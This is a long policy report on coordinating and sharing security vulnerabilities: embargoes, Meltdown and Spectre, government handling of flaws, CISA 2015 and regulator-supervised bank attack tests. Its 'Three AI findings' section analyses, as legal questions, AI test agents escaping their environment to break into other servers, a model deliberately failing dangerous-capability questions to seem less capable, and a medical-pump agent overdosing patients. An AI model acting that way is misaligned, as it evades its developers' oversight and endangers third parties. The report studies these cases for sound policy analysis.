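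Every addition makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member of an embargo has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that n members keep the secret for m months is

0.998ⁿᵐ.

In a hypothetical example, an embargo with ten parties has an 89% chance of lasting six months. With a hundred parties, the chance falls to 30%, but it rises to 74% if the embargo only needs to last six weeks. This illustrates Manion's rule that embargoes should be shorter when they include more parties.

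Companies also work at different speeds. In 2017 the OpenBSD project, which makes an operating system, fixed a set of Wi-Fi flaws called KRACK weeks before the coordinated release. Anyone who studied its public code could have spotted the change. The researcher who found KRACK decided to notify OpenBSD later in future. Coordinators may leave out a maker that patches quickly, and its users then get a shorter warning.

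The same difficulty continues after a fix is written. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the author of a component has a fix but the companies that ship the component haven't yet added it to their products. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing the maker, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of each report. The announcements leave out technical details. A pump manufacturer that uses the product then knows to ask its supplier for the fix.

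In 2020, CERT/CC opened the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform for coordinating disclosure. Previously, its staff relayed encrypted emails between the researcher and each maker. In VINCE, the parties to a case can read the same report, discuss it together, and state whether their products contain the flaw. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI, also uses VINCE.

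Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC published in 2022, is a more formal attempt. It would let different organisations' software exchange messages about a case, and it tracks each participant's handling of the report, the status of the embargo, and the state of the vulnerability. It describes the vulnerability's state with six yes-or-no facts: whether the maker knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether attack code is public, and whether attacks are under way.

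The first three facts can only become true in that order, which leaves four possible combinations. The last three can combine in eight ways, so a vulnerability can be in 4 × 8 = 32 states. An embargo makes sense in only the four states where there is still no public knowledge of the vulnerability, no attack code and no attacks. When participants disagree over timing, Vultron has them accept the shortest embargo that anyone proposes and then negotiate an extension, so a maker that wants more time cannot delay the start of the embargo. CERT/CC published Vultron as a design with a research prototype, which is not evidence that competitors will follow it under pressure.

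Someone who finds a flaw shared by several AI models has less help. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the recipients of such reports rarely coordinate with other affected parties.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-documented failure of a large embargo involved two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, from which an attacker can infer protected data such as passwords. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. Spectre let attackers trick other programs into revealing their own data. The flaws affected almost every modern processor and were most dangerous in cloud computing, where strangers run programs on the same machine.

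Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws in June 2017. It counts 216 days from report to publication, which puts the first report on 1 June and the end of the normal 90 days on 30 August. Intel (2018) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter that Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing fixes.

Knowledge of Spectre and Meltdown spread quickly. According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), ARM told some customers within ten days. Other companies' letters to Congress, summarised by SC Magazine, show that AMD and ARM informed Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Intel later gave certain computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to install fixes, on condition that they kept it secret until 9 January.

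#### How the secret came out

Work on the fixes revealed the secret. By mid-2017, researchers in Graz, Austria, had developed a Linux patch called KAISER to repair a different weakness. They did not know that it would also help against Meltdown, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them adopt a similar change unusually quickly. *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) cites an observer who recognised the signs of a security patch written "under pressure from a deadline".

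Manion dated the first public information to November 2017. In late December, an AMD engineer said in a public discussion that his company's processors handled "speculative references" differently, which pointed to the feature at fault. About a week later, someone demonstrated a working attack. Google published on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned, while some companies were still testing patches.

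This could have happened without any member breaking the embargo. An embargo on a flaw in open-source software has to hide work that developers normally do in public, and outsiders get more clues each month it lasts. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

The early release caused problems. Some Intel updates made computers unstable, some Windows updates stopped AMD machines from starting, and one of Microsoft's early patches created a worse vulnerability than the one it fixed. Manion attributed these faults to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, a lack of time. Some of the faulty patches had been in preparation for months, so the leak can't explain every fault.

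#### Why the US government learned late

Both US-CERT, the federal government's emergency team for computer security, and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January. US-CERT soon suggested replacing affected processors, which industry experts called unfeasible, according to Fortune (2018). US-CERT would probably have given better advice with months of warning.

Intel gave Congress several reasons for the delay. Before the leak, it had told only companies that could help protect users. It had no sign that attackers were using the flaws, and it judged the risk to most industrial control systems to be low. Intel said that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the fixes. It added that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January.

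The argument is reasonable for writing patches, but US-CERT's task was to prepare advice for hospitals, power companies and federal agencies. Manion, who called the overall process "reasonably successful", thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. He knew of no leaks by the government's own response teams. Over 30 years, CERT/CC had notified organisations in tens of thousands of cases, and he knew of only a few leaks by those organisations.

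Manion also said that the companies worried about fairness. A government may be a customer, a regulator or both, and a company that warns one government has to explain why it did not warn the others. Microsoft already had a programme that warned approved governments five days before publication. For Meltdown and Spectre, that warning would have come on 4 January, a day after the news broke.

At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 11 July 2018, senators were angriest that companies in China had known about Spectre and Meltdown before the US government did. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Intel told Alibaba and Lenovo, and the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that Huawei had also known before the announcement, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Thune cited Huawei's ties with the Chinese government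 but gave no evidence that the company had passed anything on. Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so both had a role in protecting users.

Intel declined an invitation to testify. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the federal government's suppliers to report vulnerabilities promptly. Thune hoped that companies would change without a law. Manion also preferred a return to voluntary notice, though he could not explain why the companies had abandoned the practice in this case.

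### When a member of the circle may have leaked

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, gives security companies details of vulnerabilities shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. Members use the time to update their products to detect attacks. Customers can take weeks to install a patch, and attackers start to study it on the day it appears, so even a short head start can protect many users. But the details would also help anyone who wanted to attack before the patch is out.

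In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher had shown the original flaws at a hacking contest in May. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, said Microsoft had notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, one day before it released its patches, and attributed attacks to three groups based in China. Bloomberg then reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from MAPP had helped the attackers.

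The timing justifies suspicion that a programme member leaked the details, because attackers who struck on 7 July could not have learned the method from patches released on 8 July. But they could have found the flaws independently or obtained the details from someone outside the programme. In August 2025, Microsoft restricted some members' access but did not publicly conclude that any of them had leaked the SharePoint details.

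In an earlier case, in 2012, Microsoft found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it from MAPP. Attack code based on confidential MAPP material had appeared online.

Microsoft's August 2025 restrictions apply to members based on their country rather than their conduct. Members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer receive sample attack code in advance. They get only a general written description when the patch comes out. Microsoft can apply this rule without proving who leaked a file, which is hard when many companies have it. The rule also delays protection for customers of firms that did not leak.

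### When a government wants to use the flaw

A government that learns of a vulnerability can warn the public or use it to break into an adversary's computers. US agencies choose between these through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which covers vulnerabilities they discover or acquire. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, a board from about ten departments and agencies considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be to spies, police and the military. Agencies are to disclose the flaw unless there is an overriding interest in keeping it secret, and the board annually reviews each flaw that stays secret.

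Supporters argue that intelligence agencies need some undisclosed flaws to watch hostile states and criminals, and that a review by several agencies is better than leaving the choice to the one that wants to use the flaw. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments sit on the board and can argue for disclosure. Critics point out that the National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such flaws, also provides the secretariat. The charter lets agencies keep some flaws acquired under confidentiality agreements out of the normal process.

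The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for years before it lost control of its attack code and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used that code to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts in England. Not all of the trusts had installed the patch.

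Much of the dispute depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. If this is rare, others are unlikely to find a flaw that an agency keeps secret. In 2017, researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities within a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the annual rate for several common products at 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate AI tools for finding flaws, so they probably understate the risk today.

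Outsiders also can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy. In its first public figures, for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities but did not say how many it had kept secret.

Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, so the government usually knows about a vulnerability before a patch exists. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

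One argument for these rules is that early notice helps a ministry protect national networks, which is what US senators wanted after Meltdown. The rules also require makers to repair their products. Chinese officials have enforced early notice. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4Shell flaw and told the foundation that maintained the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly.

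The reports could reach the state's own hackers. A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced connections between the ministry's reporting system and bodies that work with China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain a rise in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. Neither the study nor Microsoft showed which attacks, if any, began with a compulsory report.

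The two arrangements differ in what they require of private companies. The US process covers flaws that agencies already hold and does not require companies to report any. A company that reports voluntarily to a US agency must trust the agency to use the information only for defence. The European Union imposes a narrower duty than China's. Since September 2026, makers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Some attackers already know about the flaw by then, so early notice reveals less.

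### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a system without its owner's permission may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must avoid causing harm and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. The policy does not cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

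The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors and gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. A later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or affect private suits. Companies can sue under the act over unauthorised access if they can show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and they can also sue for breach of contract. A researcher who accepts a confidentiality agreement in return for a reward may lose the right to warn anyone else, and CERT/CC advises reporters to consider this before they submit anything.

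A 2024 civil case showed the limits of a charging policy. The city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher who had shown journalists that stolen city data posted online by a ransomware gang was more sensitive than officials had claimed. A judge temporarily barred him from sharing the material, and the city dropped the suit after he accepted lasting limits on what he could share. He had not tested the city's systems, so neither the hacking act nor the policy on enforcing it was at issue.

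Companies can give researchers some legal protection by promising not to sue those who follow published rules. The promise also authorises the testing, which weakens any later claim of unauthorised access. It covers only the company's own systems, so a researcher who follows a flaw from a pump into a supplier's server needs the supplier's permission too. France went further in 2016 by creating a legal safe harbour for people who report flaws in good faith to its cybersecurity agency and to no one else, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. This restriction helps keep the flaw secret, but it also leaves the agency to decide whether to warn users.

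The US policy protects research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester of AI products who shows that a pump's agent gives overdoses without any attacker involved is therefore less certain to be protected.

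## The US cybersecurity sharing law of 2015: what it protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyberattacks and vulnerabilities with the government or each other. Sharing is voluntary. Congress passed the law in December 2015 for ten years. It has lapsed twice since September 2025, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

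The law has the same initials, CISA, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that runs the government's main channel for receiving this information. The two are distinct, and companies could share information under the law without dealing with the agency.

### Which information qualifies

The protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information that is necessary to describe or identify one or more of the following:

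- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weaknesses
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, including odd activity that suggests one exists
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attack through
- malicious remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what data an attacker took
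- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Examples include a patch and a filter that blocks messages from an attacker's server. The definition excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to someone else's system without the owner's consent, so it does not cover hacking back.

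The law mainly covers break-ins and the weaknesses that make them possible, because its definitions depend on the word "unauthorised". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. A security control is a safeguard against such efforts, and a security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help to defeat a security control. A product that fails dangerously without an attacker is therefore mostly outside the law.

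To be protected, a company must also be sharing for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Section 1503 of the U.S. Code then lets it share with any other company or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". State and local governments can also take part, but foreign powers, which under US intelligence law include foreign governments, cannot. On a plain reading, CISA 2015 does not protect a company that sends a finding directly to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models.

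### Each protection and its conditions

Suppose the pump company finds a flaw in its communications library that would let an outsider change a dose, and it wants to warn its rivals and the government.

The law first protects the company from lawsuits over the warning. Under section 1505 of the U.S. Code, courts must promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the law. Because this protection covers only the sharing, the library's author could not sue the company for telling others about the flaw, but an injured patient could still sue over the injury. The section also protects companies that monitor their own systems, or someone else's with written consent. The law permits companies to operate defensive measures too, but does not protect them from lawsuits over any resulting damage.

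When information goes to the federal government, the liability shield also depends on the channel. A company that reports by email, web form or automated connection generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process. One exception covers follow-up discussion of an indicator the company has already shared. Another lets a regulated company write to its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat, so the pump company could tell the Food and Drug Administration directly. An email to another agency may still be lawful, because CISA 2015 does not restrict disclosures that other laws allow, but the company might lose the shield.

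Rivals that exchange information can raise antitrust concerns. CISA 2015 exempts private entities from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, provided they do so for cybersecurity purposes. Section 1507(e) keeps price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts illegal, so pump makers could warn each other about the flaw but could not agree to stop buying from the library's author.

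Once the government has an indicator, officials must withhold it from anyone who files a freedom-of-information request, including under state and local records laws. This is stricter than the FAA's rule for aviation programmes, which allows some disclosures. However, CISA 2015 allows disclosure in a criminal prosecution when another law requires it.

Sharing information with the federal government also does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. The company can mark what it sends as its own commercial information. The waiver clause mentions only the federal government, so a company that sends its lawyers' analysis to a competitor may lose the privilege.

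Federal, state and local authorities may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. They may use the indicators to help write or implement rules on the security of computer systems. For example, the Food and Drug Administration could learn from the pump company's report that a type of library needs closer attention. Because the ban covers only "lawful" activities, it is unclear whether it protects a company whose report reveals that it broke a rule. A regulator could probably act on the same facts if it learned them elsewhere, as the FAA can act on radar data about a pilot who reported to NASA.

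None of these protections stops a plaintiff from demanding the company's own records in discovery. The freedom-of-information exemption covers only the government's copy, and the liability shield bars only suits about the sharing itself. CISA 2015 therefore reduces L, the legal cost of reporting in the earlier inequality, but not the part that companies seem to fear most, which is discovery of their own records.

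### Personal data and sector centres

Indicators can contain personal data. For example, a fraudulent email that installs malware on a hospital's computers may include the name of the nurse who received it and details of a patient. Before sharing an indicator, a company must review it and remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. The sender's address would usually be relevant to the threat, unlike the patient's details. The duty covers only what the company knows at the time, so overlooking a name does not necessarily break the rule. Federal agencies must make similar checks before they share indicators, and they must have procedures for notifying any US person whose data they share in violation of the law.

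Many companies share information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one industry. Banks set up one of the first in 1999, and hospitals and device makers have another. A member can send a report to the centre's staff, who pass it to other members, often without the sender's name. CISA 2015 requires the government to build on the ISACs' existing role as far as possible when sharing information.

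The law's definition of a private entity includes non-profit organisations, so a privately run ISAC appears to qualify. Companies that share through one can use the liability shield and the antitrust exemption without going through the Department of Homeland Security, because that condition applies only to information sent to the federal government. Recipients must also respect lawful restrictions the sender places on an indicator, which gives embargoes some legal support. But sharing an indicator doesn't entitle a company to receive anything in return, so an ISAC that wants reciprocity must require it in its membership rules.

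### What the law produced

The government's main channel under the law is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the cybersecurity agency opened in 2016. A participant's computer sends an indicator in a standard format. Software checks it for personal data and refers doubtful cases to an analyst. The agency then removes the sender's identity and passes the indicator to other participants' computers, which can use it to block an attack. Participants include federal agencies, companies, state and local governments, ISACs and some foreign partners.

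The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has reviewed the service about every two years. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
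| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended heavily on single contributors. In 2022, a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The platform added more than 4 million items to each collection, so the total probably counts many indicators twice.

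This pattern resembles the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues modelled. Participants in AIS receive indicators whether or not they contribute any, and most of the material comes from very few of them. But free-riding may not be the main cause of the decline in participation. The inspector general blamed the agency's inadequate efforts to recruit and keep participants. Agency officials also pointed to a lack of staff and money, and to security products that did not support the standard format.

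The quality of shared indicators was a problem even when participation was rising. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), participants told the inspector general that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. For example, a hospital that receives only a suspicious internet address cannot tell whether the attack targets medical devices or online shops. The inspector general had found the same weakness in 2017 and 2018. It also could not verify the agency's claim that volume rose by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020. In 2022 the agency began scoring each indicator so that participants could filter out doubtful ones. By the 2025 review, participants were less troubled by the number of indicators than by the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their industry.

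The service cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. The inspector general approached 135 participants, but only 10 replied, and none of them was a federal agency. The private participants who spoke to the inspector general found the service useful, though satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, was more favourable, concluding that the law had contributed positively to sharing. This is compatible with the decline of AIS, since companies also share through email, meetings, ISACs and commercial services, and nobody counts everything they exchange. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications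 networks. The FBI praised the companies' cooperation in that case, but this does not show how much they would have shared without the law. Nor can anyone check whether companies report everything important, because the law lets them withhold any finding.

### Three AI findings

The definitions do not mention AI, so applying them to what AI developers find takes some interpretation.

In the first case, a language model examines the pump's communications library and finds the flaw that lets an outsider change a dose. The law clearly covers this, because it defines a vulnerability as an attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, regardless of who or what found it. If the model wrote a patch, that would be a defensive measure. The protections would apply if the developer told the library's author, other pump makers or the Department of Homeland Security.

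An AI agent in a security test might leave its test environment and break into another company's server, as test agents did in several cases in 2026. The law's definitions probably cover most of the technical details, because the method of entry, the weakness that the agent used and the harm to the server all match items in the list of indicators. The list does not require a human attacker, though this assumes that "unauthorised effort" includes an effort by software that nobody told to attack. It is less clear whether the law covers an account of why the agent did it, including its training and instructions. A developer could call these "any other attribute" of the threat, but a court might decide that they were not necessary to describe or identify it.

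Even if the law covers the whole report, it would give limited protection. The owner of the server could still sue over the intrusion. The ban on regulatory use covers only lawful activities, and the intrusion may not have been lawful. The government may also use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An accidental intrusion might not meet that act's intent requirement, but a cautious lawyer would still hesitate to send the government a full account.

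In the last case, a model deceives its developer in a test without accessing a network. For example, it might deliberately fail questions about making a pathogen to appear less capable than it is. The law probably does not cover this, because the model has not broken into anything and its answers do not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system.

A lawyer could still argue that a model's tendency to cheat on a test is a security vulnerability, because security controls include management controls as well as technical ones. If the developer uses the test to decide whether a model is safe to run on its internal network, a model that can cheat might defeat a safeguard for that network. This argument is plausible for tests that protect computer systems, but weak for a test of biological knowledge or medical advice. If a company relied on it to share the finding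 with rivals and a court disagreed, the company would have neither the liability shield nor the antitrust exemption.

The original pump fault, with 3 overdoses in 400 runs, has the same problem. The agent had permission to change doses, and no attacker was involved. The fault counts as a vulnerability only if somebody could trigger it to defeat a security control. CISA 2015 therefore probably doesn't protect a warning that the agent could kill a patient on its own, although it does protect a warning about a minor software flaw that a hacker might use.

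### Lapses and extensions

CISA 2015 first expired at the end of 30 September 2025, and a government shutdown began the next day. Congress restored the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. That extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date. It changed nothing else in the law, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

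Under section 1510 of the U.S. Code, the law's protections continue after a lapse for actions companies took before it expired. But a company that shares information during a lapse has to guess whether Congress will later renew the law retroactively. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) described uncertainty about taking part in ISACs during the first lapse.

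Little is known about how much sharing fell. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the first lapse seemed to have had a limited effect, but gave no figures. The inspector general's counts stop in 2024, before the first lapse. Officials at the cybersecurity agency had expected the volume of indicators to fall if the law expired, and the agency said it had no immediate plans to close AIS. Even if sharing did not fall, this would not show that companies can do without the law, because the lapses were short and many companies may have expected Congress to renew it.

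The law was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reported that the Senate voted 90 to 6 in August for a temporary funding bill that also extended CISA 2015 to 11 December. The House had earlier passed a version ending on 4 December, but accepted the Senate's bill in September. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups had warned that another lapse would threaten the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which depends on the law's protections.

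Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence policy bill would give CISA 2015 a longer extension, through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the section would also add a definition of AI, update the sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. The section would keep the existing requirement that the government maintain a way of sharing indicators in real time. Defining AI would not by itself protect a report about a deceptive model. For that, Congress would have to widen the definition of a cyber threat indicator or write a separate protection.

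The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed when Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep Section 1706 in the final bill. The associations represent banks, electricity companies and manufacturers, among others, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. In early November, the two chambers had still not agreed on a text, and the 2015 law was due to expire in about a month.

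### Objections on privacy and free speech

Privacy critics have opposed the law since before it passed. In 2015, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, argued that a sharing bill without adequate privacy protections was really a surveillance bill. The law overrides other privacy laws for the sharing it permits, and its liability shield stops people from suing a company that shares their data under the law's rules. The government can also use indicators for purposes beyond cybersecurity, such as investigating threats of serious economic harm, espionage or the sexual exploitation of children. The Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, is among the departments that automatically receive indicators.

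Supporters reply that companies must remove irrelevant personal data and that federal guidelines limit how long agencies keep what remains. Officials told the inspector general in 2025 that sharing had not harmed anyone's privacy or civil liberties, and that they had received no notices that personal data had been left in. GAO also found that agencies had met the law's requirements on personal data. These findings offer some reassurance, but much of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves. People rarely know that a company has shared their data, so they are unlikely to complain, and the freedom-of-information exemption makes it hard for outsiders to check.

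The free-speech objection has had more influence on the recent delays. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal that otherwise has bipartisan support because he wants it to address free speech. He has accused the cybersecurity agency of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful posts. The Supreme Court considered similar accusations against several agencies in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), but ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

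CISA 2015's definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes any action that the First Amendment protects. A political post is therefore not a threat, however false, and a company could not use the law to justify reporting its author. This answers the worry that companies will share information about people's opinions, but not Paul's complaint about the agency, whose dealings with social media companies do not depend on this law. Congress could restrict those dealings without weakening the protections for companies that report vulnerabilities.

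## Tests run with a regulator: bank cyber tests and the EU's AI sandboxes

Some regulators take part in a company's tests instead of waiting for a report. In Britain and the EU, financial regulators oversee simulated attacks on banks' working computer systems. The EU AI Act also requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes, where a company can develop and test an AI system under official supervision before selling it. In both cases the regulator is already involved when a failure appears, which makes it harder for the company to keep quiet about it.

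### Simulated attacks on banks

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, have run a programme called CBEST since 2014. Professional testers attack a bank, insurer or payment system much as criminals or a hostile state would, using intelligence about who is likely to target it. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm is tested when the regulators request it as part of routine supervision, when the firm asks for a test and they agree, or when an incident gives them reason to want one.

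The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Countries choose whether to adopt it, but the EU has since made this kind of test compulsory for many large financial firms. The requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on financial firms' computer security that has applied since January 2025. TIBER-EU is the detailed handbook for complying with DORA and its technical standards, which are binding. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Banks that the ECB selects must undergo a test at least every three years, unless the ECB changes the interval.

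An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system. These larger tests check whether a bank's staff, procedures and technology can together stop a determined attacker. They use live systems because a copy would leave out much of what attackers exploit, such as a helpdesk that resets passwords without checking who is calling.

### One test, from notice to repair

If the ECB selects a large bank for a test, it writes to a single contact there, and the bank forms a control team of a few senior people. Almost no one else at the bank knows about the test. The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, must not find out, because the test measures how they respond to an attack they believe is real. Some members of the control team are at the top of the bank's reporting chain for security incidents, so they can stop a colleague from calling the police about a simulated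 attack. Everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name.

#### Scope and intelligence

The bank then lists its critical functions, such as processing payments, and the systems that support them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a target for the testers, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The bank's management and a test manager appointed by the regulator both approve the scope. In CBEST, the regulator first names the important services, and the firm then proposes the systems that support them. This makes it harder for a firm to leave out a service it knows to be weak.

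Next, an outside intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires the company to develop at least three attack scenarios, including one that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information.

If this research uncovers a weakness too dangerous to leave open until the test, the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the intelligence company to tell the control group at once. The firm may repair the weakness immediately but should tell the regulator, so that the flaw is still on record. The testers can then simulate the flaw during the attack.

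#### The attack and the halt rules

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks under TIBER-EU. The testers might send fraudulent emails to get into the bank's network, then move from one system to another towards the flags. They update the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

Unlike criminals, testers can't spend months on preparation or ignore the law. If they get stuck, they may receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, with the approval of the control team and test manager. In this made-up case, the testers fail to break in for three weeks and receive an ordinary employee's account. They then find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet and reach the payment system. The report must record the leg-up because only the bank's inner defences failed.

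The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system, although the ECB's guide for large banks requires the test manager to agree to a pause. Contracts forbid testers from making uncontrolled changes to data, interrupting critical services, or threatening or bribing staff. In CBEST, a firm can also have the testers stop once they could launch a destructive attack. CBEST testers need the firm's authorisation for every system in scope, or they could break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking.

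If the defenders catch the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work through the rest of a scenario together, and that time counts towards the 12 weeks.

#### Replay and repair

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers write their report within four weeks. The defenders then write their own, matching each step of the attack with what they saw at the time. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams meet to replay it step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also explore attacks the testers did not try. This exercise is called purple teaming, and the ECB made it mandatory when it revised the framework. The replay can show whether an alarm failed to sound or was ignored, two problems that need different repairs.

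In the last step, the bank writes a repair plan that gives each weakness's cause, the remedy, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. In CBEST, supervisors track the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm must confirm when it has finished each one.

#### What the regulator receives

The regulator sees the intelligence findings, the plan of attack, the test results and the repair plan. Under CBEST, the firm first removes personal data and technical details such as server names and internet addresses. This makes a leak from the regulator less useful to an attacker, but still lets the regulator learn, for example, that a stolen password gave access to payments.

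A bank chooses and pays its testers, so it could try to make its results look better. CBEST has defences against this. The Bank of England accredits the testing companies, and they must report a client that excludes vulnerable systems, warns its defenders, alters a report or presses for a favourable result. Standard contract terms let the regulator demand drafts as well as final reports. The testers also assess how well the bank detects and responds to attacks, and it cannot vet that assessment before the regulator receives it.

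These rules give CBEST a better check on completeness than NASA's reporting system or the US cybersecurity sharing law, which both depend on what people choose to submit. In CBEST, outside testers find the faults and have a duty to report interference. But a testing company might not report a client because it could lose future work. The check also covers only the systems in scope and the attacks the testers had time to try.

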